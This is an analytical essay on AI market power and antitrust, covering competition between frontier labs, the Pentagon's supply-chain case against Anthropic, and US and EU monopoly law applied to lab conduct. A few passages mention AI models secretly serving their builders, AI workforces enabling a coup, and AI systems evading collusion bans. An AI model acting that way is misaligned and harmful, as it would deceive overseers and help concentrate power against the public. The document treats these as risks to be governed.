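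Davidson and colleagues also agree with the neo-Brandeisians that several labs are safer than one. If a single lab is far ahead, nobody outside it has the expertise to check whether its models secretly serve the people who built them. The government and the armed forces would also depend entirely on that lab.

The older tradition doesn't have a good answer to the loss of employees' consent. Breaking up Standard Oil in 1911 produced 34 companies, each of which still needed thousands of workers. If a court split an AI lab into four, each could still replace its staff with AI. Smaller companies probably do have less political influence, as some neo-Brandeisians would reply, but workers would have no more leverage over four companies that don't need them than over one. Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup would still be serious with several equally capable labs, because an executive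 or head of state needs control of only one large AI workforce to attempt it.

### Slow institutions, rival labs and open models

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative, but expect its effects to come only as fast as people and organizations change. Before a hospital or ministry can replace its staff with a better model, it has to change its procedures, decide who is liable for mistakes and win over the people affected. If they are right, voters and legislators will have time to respond before most workers lose their leverage. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This could leave people doing the last few percent of AI research, which would greatly limit how much that research speeds up.

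Kapoor and colleagues' argument is weakest when applied to the AI labs. A lab can change how it works without waiting for customers or regulators, its employees are used to new tools, and much of its work is code that a computer can test. At Anthropic, for example, Claude does a rapidly growing share of the research. A lab could therefore gain a large automated workforce while organizations elsewhere were still rewriting their procedures. Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously, but they don't assume it leads to superintelligence.

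Hadshar also gives several reasons why power might stay spread out. There may be a low limit to how good AI can get at important abilities such as persuasion. More companies may reach the frontier if progress comes to depend less on expensive training. People who want to seize power may hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against them.

The number of frontier developers has grown. Davidson and colleagues found that four groups built the models with the highest training costs in a dataset from the research group Epoch AI between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. They still expect fewer frontier developers in the long run, mainly because of rising costs and the possibility that governments will merge the labs for security reasons. They made that forecast in April 2025, and the best open-weight models are still only some months behind the frontier.

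Open-weight models give everyone access to similar skill, but not to the same amount of work. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could perform about $10^{23}$ calculations a second, and cite estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$. If AI became as efficient as the brain, that company could run between

$$\frac{10^{23}}{10^{17}} = 1 \text{ million} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{10^{23}}{10^{13}} = 10 \text{ billion}$$

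copies at once. The range is so wide that it is hardly a forecast. But whatever the true number is, a small company with a thousandth of the chips could run only about a thousandth as many copies of the same model. Ownership of chips and data centres therefore matters even if every model is free to download.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Governments have courts, police and armies, which AI companies lack. The US government's dispute with Anthropic shows how a state can use this power against a lab, and why that isn't always reassuring.

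Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

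On 25 September, a divided federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion, finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's ability to influence its own models (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). It adds that in August a federal court in California found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

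Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

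Hegseth could cut off Claude partly because other companies sold comparable models. The same threat against a lab with a long lead would have hurt the armed forces more and the lab less. So competition between labs makes the state a stronger check on each of them, but it also helps a government find a supplier that won't restrict how it uses the models. Anthropic's two restrictions were a check on the state, and the government used its power to punish the company for keeping them. The episode is fairly reassuring for someone worried about monopoly, but a bad sign for someone worried that a small group in government might gain unchecked power through AI.

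Carvalho expects governments and labs to cooperate more often than they fight. Under pressure to compete with China, a government might fund the leading labs, exempt them from ordinary rules and protect them from competitors. A state that has tied its security to two or three companies would be slow to punish them. Hadshar imagines a president in the 2030s who tries to block a merger that would put 60 percent of the computing capacity for American AI under one company. Officials give up on blocking it after AI systems built by one of the merging companies forecast economic collapse.

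### Differences of kind and of degree

AI's breadth is a large difference of degree. Electricity and cloud computing also serve almost every industry, and their suppliers can also cut customers off. The difference would become one of kind if businesses could no longer return to human workers or switch to another model, which isn't the case today.

So far, AI-assisted research also makes frontier labs different from Big Tech only in degree. It has sped up progress, but several labs have the same tools, and those behind can still catch up. A lab that automated the last few percent of its research before anyone else might have a position that no search engine or cloud company has ever had. The evidence doesn't show whether its lead would grow or fade.

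Automated labor could let a company act without its employees' consent, which is a different kind of problem from market power. Standard Oil, Google and every other powerful company have needed thousands of people who could refuse to cooperate, and so has every government. The economics of monopoly doesn't depend on this check, and more competition wouldn't restore it. Its loss is still mostly a prediction, because even the AI labs depend on their staff, but no earlier case shows how a society would cope.

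When a lab keeps a model for its own use, it does something different in kind from anything a search engine or social network could do, though not from what a hedge fund does. This matters more with AI because the same model can do so many kinds of work. Market shares, price comparisons and concentration indexes cover what companies sell, so they would leave out a model the lab kept to itself, however much it could do with that model.

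## Matching each harm to what antitrust law forbids

Some of the harms described so far come from high prices or excluded rivals, which antitrust law exists to stop. Others come from what an AI company could do with its own models and money. A court can act only if the company has broken a rule, and American rules on monopolies come mostly from disputes in older industries, such as telephones, cigarettes and ski resorts.

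### What a plaintiff has to prove

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, reprinted in the American Bar Association's *Monopolization and Related Offenses*, doesn't define "monopolize". Under the Supreme Court's test in *Grinnell* (1966), a company monopolizes if it has monopoly power in a defined market and gained or kept that power deliberately, rather than by growing through a better product, business skill or luck. The federal district court in Washington drew the same distinction in *United States of America et al v. Google LLC* (2023).

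In *Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington explained how to judge a company's conduct. The plaintiff must show harm to competition, not just to one competitor. The company can then offer a legitimate reason, such as an improvement to its product, and the plaintiff must rebut it or show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Microsoft lost even though Windows is as intangible as a language model. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) contrasts today's intangible assets, such as data, with the physical ones courts used to deal with, but it mistakenly counts operating systems as physical.

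The Supreme Court has added rules for particular kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | Case | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to deal with a rival | *Aspen Skiing* (1985) | A monopolist can break the law by ending a profitable arrangement with a rival in order to weaken it |
| Refusing to deal with a rival | *Trinko* (2004) | Companies normally have no duty to help rivals, and *Aspen* is near the limit of liability |
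| Pricing below cost | *Brooke Group* (1993) | The plaintiff must prove that prices were below cost and that the company could realistically recoup its losses later |
| Parallel conduct | *Twombly* (2007) | Acting alike is legal without an agreement, and a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible |
| Lobbying | *Noerr* (1961), *Pennington* (1965) | Companies may ask the government for measures that hurt their rivals, unless the request is a sham |

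Most claims against an AI lab would currently fail before a judge considered the lab's conduct, because by Du's estimate even OpenAI had only 34 percent of the market in early 2026. To test the rules on conduct, suppose a lab has 80 percent of a properly defined market for frontier models.

### A lab cuts off a competing application

In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding application Windsurf only a few days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude models. The press had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic sold its own coding tool. Windsurf could still offer other companies' models, so it would have struggled to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power. The case would be much closer against a lab with 80 percent of the market.

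The defendant in *Aspen* owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado. It stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that competitor tickets to its own mountains, even at full retail price. The smaller company's market share fell from about 20 percent to 11 percent in four years. In *Trinko*, Verizon had been slow to share parts of its telephone network that it had never sold voluntarily. A lab with a public price list looks more like the ski company, because it has already chosen to sell to the application's developer and is turning down a price it accepts from others.

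Lower courts have made it harder to win claims that a monopolist illegally cut off a rival. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), Microsoft had withdrawn technical information that the maker of WordPerfect needed for Windows 95. A federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft because the company hadn't given up short-term profit by withdrawing it. Suppose a lab earns $20 million a year in profit from supplying an application, and that cutting off the application would immediately bring the lab customers worth $30 million a year. The lab would be $10 million better off, so it would have sacrificed nothing and would probably win. If the customers were worth only $5 million, the lab would have to explain why it gave up $15 million. The test is therefore easiest to pass for a lab that takes its rival's customers quickly, which seems backwards.

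Some former enforcers think courts and defendants read *Trinko* too broadly. In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks*, Kades complains that defence lawyers rely on a partial quotation from it, and argues that a refusal meant to create or maintain a monopoly can still be illegal. Kanter (2026), in *Antitrust for the AI Era*, cites *Viamedia* (2020), in which an appeals court revived a claim that Comcast had shut a rival out of the systems for placing local cable advertisements. Comcast had argued that *Trinko* ended such claims, but the court replied that "Trinko itself said just the opposite". A developer whose application was cut off by a dominant lab would therefore have a real but difficult case. The case would be stronger if the lab kept selling to everyone except its competitors.

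It would have a much better case in Europe. Brattle's *Generative AI Drawing the US Battle Lines* (2024) notes that American enforcers face limiting case law that enforcers elsewhere don't. EU courts presume dominance at a 50 percent market share. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), they found an abuse when a chemical maker stopped supplying a drug company because it wanted to make the drug itself. A lab that launches a coding tool and then cuts off a coding application is doing almost the same thing, though it could defend itself by proving a safety risk or a shortage of chips.

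Neo-Brandeisians would change the American result with structural presumptions, which let a court infer harm from a company's market share. Under a 2021 bill from Senator Amy Klobuchar, courts would have presumed that exclusionary conduct by a company with more than half of a market risked harming competition, unless the company proved otherwise. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court objected that forced sharing discourages investment and makes judges set prices and terms. This is a serious problem for AI, because a judge would have to decide how much scarce computing capacity a lab owes its rival. A ban on treating rivals worse than other customers would be easier to enforce.

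### A lab sells access below cost

Suppose an answer costs 60 cents to supply, and research and training add another 30 cents per answer. A lab that charges 70 cents loses 20 cents per answer overall, but it would pass the variable-cost test that most American appeals courts use for predatory pricing.

If the lab charged 50 cents for 10 billion answers a year, it would lose $1 billion on serving them and could fail the cost test. Losses like this are plausible for some products. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscriptions because people used them more than expected. But the plaintiff would still have to prove recoupment. If the competitive price was 70 cents and the lab could later charge 80 cents for the same number of answers, it would gain $1 billion a year. Even ignoring interest, it would need a full year without serious competition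 to recover each year of losses. If rivals returned within six months, it would recover no more than half. The claim would probably fail unless the plaintiff could show that rivals would stay away.

EU law differs on both parts of the test. Under *AKZO* (1991), a dominant company's price can be illegal if it is above variable cost but below total cost and is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The lab that charged 70 cents could therefore lose if its internal documents revealed such a plan. Under *Tetra Pak* (1996), the Commission doesn't have to prove that the company could recoup its losses.

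In 2020 the Democratic majority of a US House antitrust subcommittee recommended dropping the recoupment requirement too. The usual objection is that customers like low prices, and a company afraid of being sued may not cut them. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, argues more broadly that enforcers have to weigh the benefits of stopping harmful conduct against the useful innovation and investment they might deter. The objection has some force while AI prices are falling so quickly, but less if a rich company prices below its running costs and only smaller rivals are likely to run out of money.

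### A lab keeps its best model for itself

American law would almost certainly allow this. In *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak* (1979), a federal appeals court held that Kodak didn't have to tell competing camera makers about its new film before launching it. Kodak planned to sell that film, whereas a lab that has never sold its best model has no existing dealings to cut off, so *Aspen* wouldn't help a rival who wanted access. The lab's market share would also be hard to calculate, since the model has no sales.

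The result would probably be the same under EU law. Article 102 mentions limiting technical development to the prejudice of consumers, but EU courts force a company to share its inventions only in exceptional circumstances, for instance when others can't compete without them. If the lab used the model only for its own research, a competitor would have to prove that nobody else could develop a comparable research tool. The 2025 ruling on Android Auto wouldn't help the competitor, because it concerned a platform that Google had built for others to use.

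Neo-Brandeisians could argue that a model nobody can do without is an essential facility, like the only railway bridge into a city, and that its owner should have to share it. Such a duty would reduce the reward for inventing the model and could also be dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the methods their unreleased models used to find weaknesses in internet cryptography, and no antitrust judge should want to decide when such a model goes on sale. A court could instead order a lab to treat its customers equally, but that would not change the gap between those customers and the lab.

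### Four labs raise prices in parallel

Four labs can hold prices up without ever discussing them. Suppose $n$ labs split a monthly profit of $\Pi$ equally while prices are high. A lab that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one month, after which a price war leaves nothing for anyone. If high prices would otherwise last $T$ months, each lab does better by keeping them high when

$$\frac{T}{n}\,\Pi > \Pi, \quad \text{so} \quad T > n$$

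To sustain high prices, four labs need to expect them to last only a little more than four months, while fourteen labs would need to expect more than fourteen. Published price lists make high prices easier to sustain because everyone notices a cut at once. Frequent new models make them harder to sustain because the price set for last month's model is a poor guide to what the next one should cost.

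If labs matched each other's price increases without agreeing to, customers would pay as much as if the labs had fixed prices in secret. But under *Twombly*, a court would dismiss the customers' lawsuit unless they alleged facts suggesting an agreement, such as a message between executives or a price increase that made no sense for one lab unless it knew the others would follow. *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* (Crane, 2024) predicts that AI systems will become good at avoiding the traditional bans on collusion and exclusion, which would make such evidence even rarer. If labs openly agreed to slow development, however, nobody would need to infer that an agreement existed.

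The result is similar in the EU. Its courts don't infer an agreement from parallel prices if there is another plausible explanation, such as companies watching each other. Several companies can jointly hold a dominant position, but the Commission would still have to prove abuse. EU law does ban "unfair" prices, including those set by a dominant company acting alone, but it is very hard to prove what a fair price for a frontier model would be.

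Neo-Brandeisians want the FTC to make wider use of its power over unfair methods of competition. In November 2022, under Khan, the agency issued a policy statement covering practices that make silent coordination easier. The agency said it could sometimes act without defining a market or proving market power. Republican commissioner Christine Wilson objected that companies couldn't tell in advance what was illegal.

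An older decision, from 1984, may be a bigger obstacle. The FTC had used the same power against four makers of a lead additive for petrol, which gave customers advance notice of price rises and promised each customer the lowest price offered to anyone. An appeals court threw out the order because the agency hadn't shown that the companies had agreed to act together, had meant to harm competition or lacked legitimate business reasons. The four labs would rely heavily on that decision.

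In Britain, however, the CMA can order changes after a market investigation even if no company has broken the law. Its predecessor, the Competition Commission, used this power in 2009 to make the owner of London's three largest airports sell two of them.

### A lab enters industry after industry

Suppose a lab uses AI workers to enter 20 industries, each with sales of $100 billion a year, and wins 10 percent of each. It would take in $200 billion a year but add only 100 points to the concentration index in each industry. Courts rarely find even attempted monopolization when a company has less than 30 percent of a market. Customers would gain a new supplier, probably a cheaper one, and antitrust law treats that as competition. If accountants lose their jobs to the lab's AI, that isn't an antitrust violation either.

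The lab could still break the law by how it enters an industry. It might refuse to sell its model to insurers unless they also bought its claims service, or it might buy a leading company in each industry, which would trigger merger law. EU law goes further if the lab is dominant in models. The EU's highest court confirmed in 2024 that Google had abused its dominance by placing its own shopping service above others in search results, so a lab that gave its own insurance business better access to its models than other insurers could also be found to have abused its dominance. But neither legal system stops a lab from entering 20 industries with better and cheaper services.

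Some reformers have proposed breaking up companies without proof of bad conduct. In 1968 a presidential task force proposed this for industries where four or fewer companies made at least 70 percent of sales. Such a law might apply to the labs' own market, but it wouldn't reach a company with 10 percent of every market. In 2021 Senator Josh Hawley proposed barring companies worth more than $100 billion from buying others. That rule would depend on total size, but a lab with AI workers may not need to buy other companies to grow. To reach such a lab, Congress would have to limit growth itself, which would punish the company for serving customers well and hurt those customers.

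Crane thinks the new technologies can grow almost without limit and will leave a few enormous firms in charge of much of the economy. He expects some form of regulation to replace an order built on competition. Kapoor and colleagues would add that hospitals, banks and insurers change slowly, so such a firm might take decades to build. Either way, a judge who looks at each industry separately won't notice such a firm forming.

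### A lab turns profit into political influence

The railroads in *Noerr* hired a publicity firm to turn the public and legislators against trucking companies. The firm disguised its material as the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court called the campaign unethical but held that the Sherman Act didn't apply, because people have a right to petition their government. An AI company that spends its profits on a similar campaign has the same protection. The main exception is a sham, such as filing hopeless lawsuits just to burden a rival.

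AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics, though not all on the same side. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours more regulation. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown. Asking for an exemption is legal even if the coordination would not be. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the customers who sued the four labs over the slowdown don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

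EU competition law has no general rule against lobbying either. It is somewhat stricter about deceiving officials. In 2012, the EU's highest court upheld a finding against AstraZeneca for misleading patent offices to keep cheaper drugs off the market.

On political influence, the neo-Brandeisians appeal to the democratic purpose of the Sherman Act. They argue that if Congress wanted to keep industrialists from ruling like kings, courts could stop concentrations of wealth before their owners turned them into political power. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* likewise treats democracy and citizens' autonomy as at stake in AI markets. The claim about Congress's purpose is well supported, but it gives judges no measure of how much influence is too much. Enforcing the act on this basis would also give officials a reason to sue companies whose politics they dislike, and the Pentagon's treatment of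 Anthropic shows that this risk is more than theoretical. Limits on political spending that apply to every company would address the harm more directly, though the Supreme Court has struck many of them down.

### Monopolization suits over AI

Private plaintiffs have begun to test these rules in court, mostly without success so far. In the most prominent suit, two of Elon Musk's companies, X Corp and xAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025 over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. In their complaint, *xAI vs Apple and OpenAI* (2025), they allege that OpenAI has at least 80 percent of the market for generative AI chatbots. A share that high would normally be enough to show monopoly power, but Du's figure of 34 percent for language-model services would not, so the result may depend on how a jury defines the market.

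Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case but stressed that he was not judging its merits (CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*). He set it for a trial period starting on 19 October 2026 (MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026*, 2025). Five weeks before then, Musk's companies settled with Apple on secret terms and gave up the right to sue it again over the same claims. Pittman left the claims against OpenAI in place (Katz's *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, 2026). He has since refused to let OpenAI see the settlement because he found it irrelevant to those claims (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

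Apple and OpenAI deny wrongdoing and say their arrangement was never exclusive (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). Apple's later deal with Google for Gemini supports them on exclusivity. A partnership that leaves Apple free to add other models is much harder to challenge than Google's old search contracts.

A suit by ChatGPT subscribers, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), is closer to the worries about cloud partnerships. The subscribers allege that Microsoft used its control over OpenAI's computing capacity to hold back a competitor, and that ChatGPT's prices per token reached 100 to 200 times those of rivals. The price comparison is doubtful because a cheaper model may be worse. A California judge refused to send the case to private arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit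 Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

Musk's separate lawsuit against OpenAI produced no antitrust ruling. The judge put its antitrust claims on hold indefinitely in April 2025 (Atkins (2025), in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*), and in May 2026 a jury found for OpenAI on the remaining claims because Musk had sued too late. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026) argues that the trial still raised the main competition question of whether frontier labs will be independent of the technology giants.

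Cloud companies have faced similar claims. In December 2025, a Seattle judge dismissed part of a network company's suit against Amazon because the company didn't adequately allege that Amazon had attempted to monopolize cloud computing, though the company may try again (Mealey's *Antitrust Claims Against AWS Dismissed In Dispute With Network Services Provider* (2025)).

News publishers complain instead about how Google uses its power as a buyer. In *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, Singh and Scott Morton (2025) explain that a publisher can't keep its articles out of Google's AI products without losing visibility in search. They argue that this is illegal tying and an abuse of buying power under Section 2. Two newspaper companies made a related argument in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and lost (Law360, *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit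 Over AI Tools*). Singh and Scott Morton also call Google's terms an exploitative abuse. That argument fits European law better, because Article 102 bans unfair trading terms as well as the exclusion of rivals. The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in December 2025. Barnett, who opposes early antitrust action, would strengthen intellectual property rights instead. This may be more practical for publishers, because a copyright owner doesn't have to prove that anyone has a monopoly.

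### What enforcers have said

American enforcers of both parties have treated AI as a market where old monopolies might spread. In June 2024 Kanter, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told the *Financial Times* that he was looking for "monopoly choke points" in AI. The next month the FTC, the Justice Department, the CMA and the European Commission warned in a joint statement of concentrated control over chips, data and expertise, and of partnerships that could steer the market. In *The Antitrust Implications of AI Systems with David Lawrence* (2024), a podcast from the legal website Lawfare, the editor Alan Rozenshtein interviewed Kanter's policy director about how competition law applies to both the makers and the users of AI models.

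Gail Slater ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Trump from March 2025 until February 2026. When the hearings on Google's search remedy opened, she warned that without strong measures Google would control not only search but also new technologies such as AI. In a speech that month she argued that conservatives should fear private power as well as government power, which is close to the neo-Brandeisian view. But she also described antitrust as law enforcement rather than regulation. An official who sees it that way will sue over an exclusive contract but can do little about a lab that grows legally.

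Opponents of early action dispute the theory behind these warnings. Abbott and Marar (2025), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, question whether the big platforms' data makes generative AI prone to monopoly. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, accepts that falling computing costs may let more firms compete but thinks enforcers should act against exclusionary conduct whether or not the market is becoming more competitive. That seems right, because a company can use an illegal contract to delay competition that would otherwise have arrived.

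### Years in court

| Case | Began | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US v. IBM | January 1969 | The government dropped it in January 1982 | 13 years |
| US v. AT&T | November 1974 | A settlement led to a break-up in January 1984 | 9 years |
| US v. Microsoft | May 1998 | An appeals court cancelled a break-up in 2001, and a judge approved most of a settlement in November 2002 | 4½ years |
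| EU v. Google (shopping) | November 2010 | The Commission fined Google in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024 | Almost 14 years |
| US v. Google (search) | October 2020 | Both sides have appealed | 6 years so far |

When the Justice Department sued Google in 2020, OpenAI's best model was GPT-3. If language-model prices kept falling at the rate in the OECD's index, they would drop by almost 99 percent during a six-year case, and an order to share the model at issue would be nearly worthless by the end. A judge can issue a temporary order before trial, but the plaintiff must first show that it will probably win, which is hard when there is no agreed definition of the market.

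A slow case can still change behaviour, though this doesn't help much when the conduct is legal. Many historians of the industry think the IBM case made the company more cautious, and IBM began to sell its software separately from its computers in 1969. Private plaintiffs can also win three times their losses, so even a distant trial gives a lab a reason to be careful about its contracts.

If a court finds a violation, it must also choose a remedy. It can simply cancel an exclusive contract, but a duty to supply a competitor needs years of supervision over prices, speed and access to new versions. Breaking up a lab would be easier in one respect than breaking up Standard Oil, because a court could give every successor a complete copy of the lab's models, whereas Standard Oil's refineries had to be divided. But the court couldn't copy the researchers or the chips, which would matter more than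 the models within a year or so.

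## Choosing rules beyond antitrust

A legislature can impose duties that antitrust courts won't. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to share its telephone network, but in *Trinko* the Supreme Court refused to read the same duty into the Sherman Act. The Federal Communications Commission carried out more than 100 rulemakings and other actions to implement the 1996 act, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*. Courts struck down parts of the commission's sharing rules, and by 2005 it had withdrawn one of the most important. A comparable law for AI would need an agency that can keep revising the rules.

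### Separation and equal access

Narechania and Sitaraman want to borrow tools from the law governing railroads, telephones and power companies. *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution* (McNish, 2025) traces the idea of natural monopoly to the late nineteenth century, when it was used to explain industries like these.

One tool is structural separation, which bars a company from owning two connected layers of the stack. In 1906 Congress banned railroads from carrying most goods they produced, because a railroad that mined coal could give its own coal the best service. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a cloud company from owning a frontier lab. The cloud company would then have less reason to withhold computing capacity from competing labs or to study their usage while building a rival model.

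However, contracts could preserve much of the conflict even after separation. In the earlier example of Google and Anthropic, Google's reluctance to compete came mostly from its cloud contract and only a little from its shares. Separation can also prevent useful competition. Google developed its own AI chips partly because it had its own services to run on them, and a law against combining the two might have left Nvidia without its main challenger.

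Equal-access duties require a company to serve competitors on the same terms as other customers, without changing who owns it. *Key Legal Insights from Professor Tejas Narechania*, a summary of a talk, lists access to dominant firms' basic tools and datasets, and a ban on those firms favouring their own products. The advocacy group Public Knowledge has suggested utility-style regulation of cloud computing to guarantee fair access. An equal-access duty would help an application such as Windsurf, because a dominant lab couldn't keep selling to banks and insurers while cutting off a coding rival. But the lab could still sell the rival slow or unreliable service at the standard price.

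### Neutral inference

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes a way to detect that kind of discrimination. Application developers often buy inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, from labs that also sell competing applications. Besanson and Celani expect that a lab trying to weaken these customers would answer their requests more slowly, withhold features, or have its own assistant send users elsewhere.

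The proposed "neutral inference" duties would apply only to a service that works as "cognitive infrastructure", which means it meets three conditions. Applications must depend on it so much that switching would require costly re-engineering or make the product measurably worse. The lab must compete with its own customers, and it must be able to give them worse service without changing its prices.

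To decide whether to impose the duties, a regulator would check whether a meaningful set of products depends on the service, whether there is a lasting gap between the service and its closest substitutes, and whether the lab is expanding into major applications. It wouldn't have to define a market or prove that rivals can't survive without the service. But Besanson and Celani don't specify how many products must depend on the service or how large the gap must be, so lawyers would probably argue about those thresholds instead.

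| Duty | What the lab would have to do |
|---|---|
| Equal service quality | Serve outside customers as well as its own applications, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk |
| Disclosure of routing | Keep records that auditors can check of which tools its assistant could have used, which it chose, and whether business deals affected the choice |
| Fair terms | Offer similar buyers non-discriminatory terms and resolve disputes quickly |

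To test service quality, an auditor would compare similar requests from the same region and under the same type of contract. A gap of more than about 15 percent that lasted through a seven-day window would count against the lab unless it could document a good reason. Suppose 95 percent of requests from the lab's own coding tool finish within 2 seconds, while a rival's tool takes 2.4 seconds to reach the same share. If that 20 percent gap lasted all seven days, the lab would have to explain it. The reason might be that the lab placed its own tool's servers next to the model, which is a real efficiency.

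Comparing refusal rates requires larger samples. If the lab refuses 1 percent of its own tool's requests and 1.2 percent of the rival's, the gap is again 20 percent. With 10,000 requests from each, that means 100 refusals against 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a million requests from each, the same gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

Besanson and Celani want regular audits, temporary orders when auditors find discrimination, and penalties tied to the lab's inference revenue. The proposal is one of the easier ones to try because auditors wouldn't need model weights or private user data. But a lab could hold the gap at 14 percent, and Besanson and Celani cite research suggesting that a gatekeeper may prefer to keep its rivals "living but not thriving". A lab might also use a new model in its own coding tool for three months before selling it to anyone.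 That would treat all outside buyers alike, so the regulator would have to count access to new versions as part of service quality.

### Regulated rates

A utility regulator usually adds up a company's costs and allows a limited return on its investment:

$$R = E + D + rB$$

Here $R$ is the revenue the company may collect, $E$ its operating costs, $D$ the yearly loss in value of its equipment, $B$ what the equipment is worth, and $r$ the permitted return. Suppose a dominant lab spends $6 billion a year on staff and electricity and has $20 billion of chips that last four years. If the permitted return is 10 percent, it may collect $6 + 5 + 2 = 13$ billion dollars.

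This would stop the lab from charging up to the wage of the worker its AI replaces. But suppose its engineers then learn to serve the same customers with half the chips. At the next review, its permitted revenue falls to $6 + 2.5 + 1 = 9.5$ billion dollars. Customers gain, but the lab's profit falls from $2 billion to $1 billion because it became more efficient. Regulators often deal with this by fixing prices for several years and letting the company keep any savings until the next review. That works better for electricity than for models that become obsolete within months.

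Choosing what to cap is also hard. A lab could obey a cap on the price per token and still charge more for the same job by selling a model that uses more tokens. It could also add an access fee, as in Athey and Scott Morton's economic model.

A country that buys its AI from abroad also can't easily inspect a foreign lab's costs. In *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, Bryson (2026) proposes treaties between groups of countries. Governments could join or leave these treaties quickly, but tax revenue from the regulated companies would give them a reason to stay.

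### Public options

A public option is a government-funded service that people can use instead of a private one. It could be a publicly owned model, or a data centre that rents capacity to universities and small developers. It would reduce their dependence on companies that compete with them and limit what private sellers could charge.

Governments would struggle to match private spending. In 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", to be spent over several years, while four American companies plan to invest about $740 billion in 2026 alone. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state-run lab could win at the frontier, because it would compete for the same scarce chips and the same engineers, some of whom Meta reportedly offered $100 million. They think public money would mostly displace private investment, but they favour a state lab that pursues a specific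 goal the market neglects.

A public option can be useful without reaching the frontier. A government could run a good open-weight model on public machines at far lower cost. Customers would then have an alternative if a lab cut them off, though it would be some months behind the best model. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* goes further and lists a nationalized supply of compute as a last resort.

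### How developers might respond

A rule can backfire if developers change their prices in response. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a two-period economic model. An established developer first chooses its fee and its openness, meaning how much information and tooling it provides to help customers adapt its AI model. A business customer then builds an application. In the second period, a low-priced competitor arrives and the customer can switch.

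Experience with the first model makes the customer want to stay, while the published information makes the competitor's model easier to adopt. If $Q_1$ is the customer's use of the model in the first period, $k$ the strength of learning from that use, and $\eta_1$ the developer's openness, the customer stays when

$$kQ_1 \ge \eta_1$$

When learning is strong, the developer charges a low fee in the first period because heavy use will keep the customer from leaving later. If the government requires full openness, the customer will leave anyway, so the developer charges a high fee in the first period instead. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" if the harm in the first period exceeds the benefit in the second.

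Their formulas show how this can happen. The table uses the fees and costs from one of their illustrations, with $k = 0.26$.

| | Developer chooses openness | Full openness required |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| First-period fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Use in the first period | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Use in the second period | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Total welfare | 158.7 | 154.2 |

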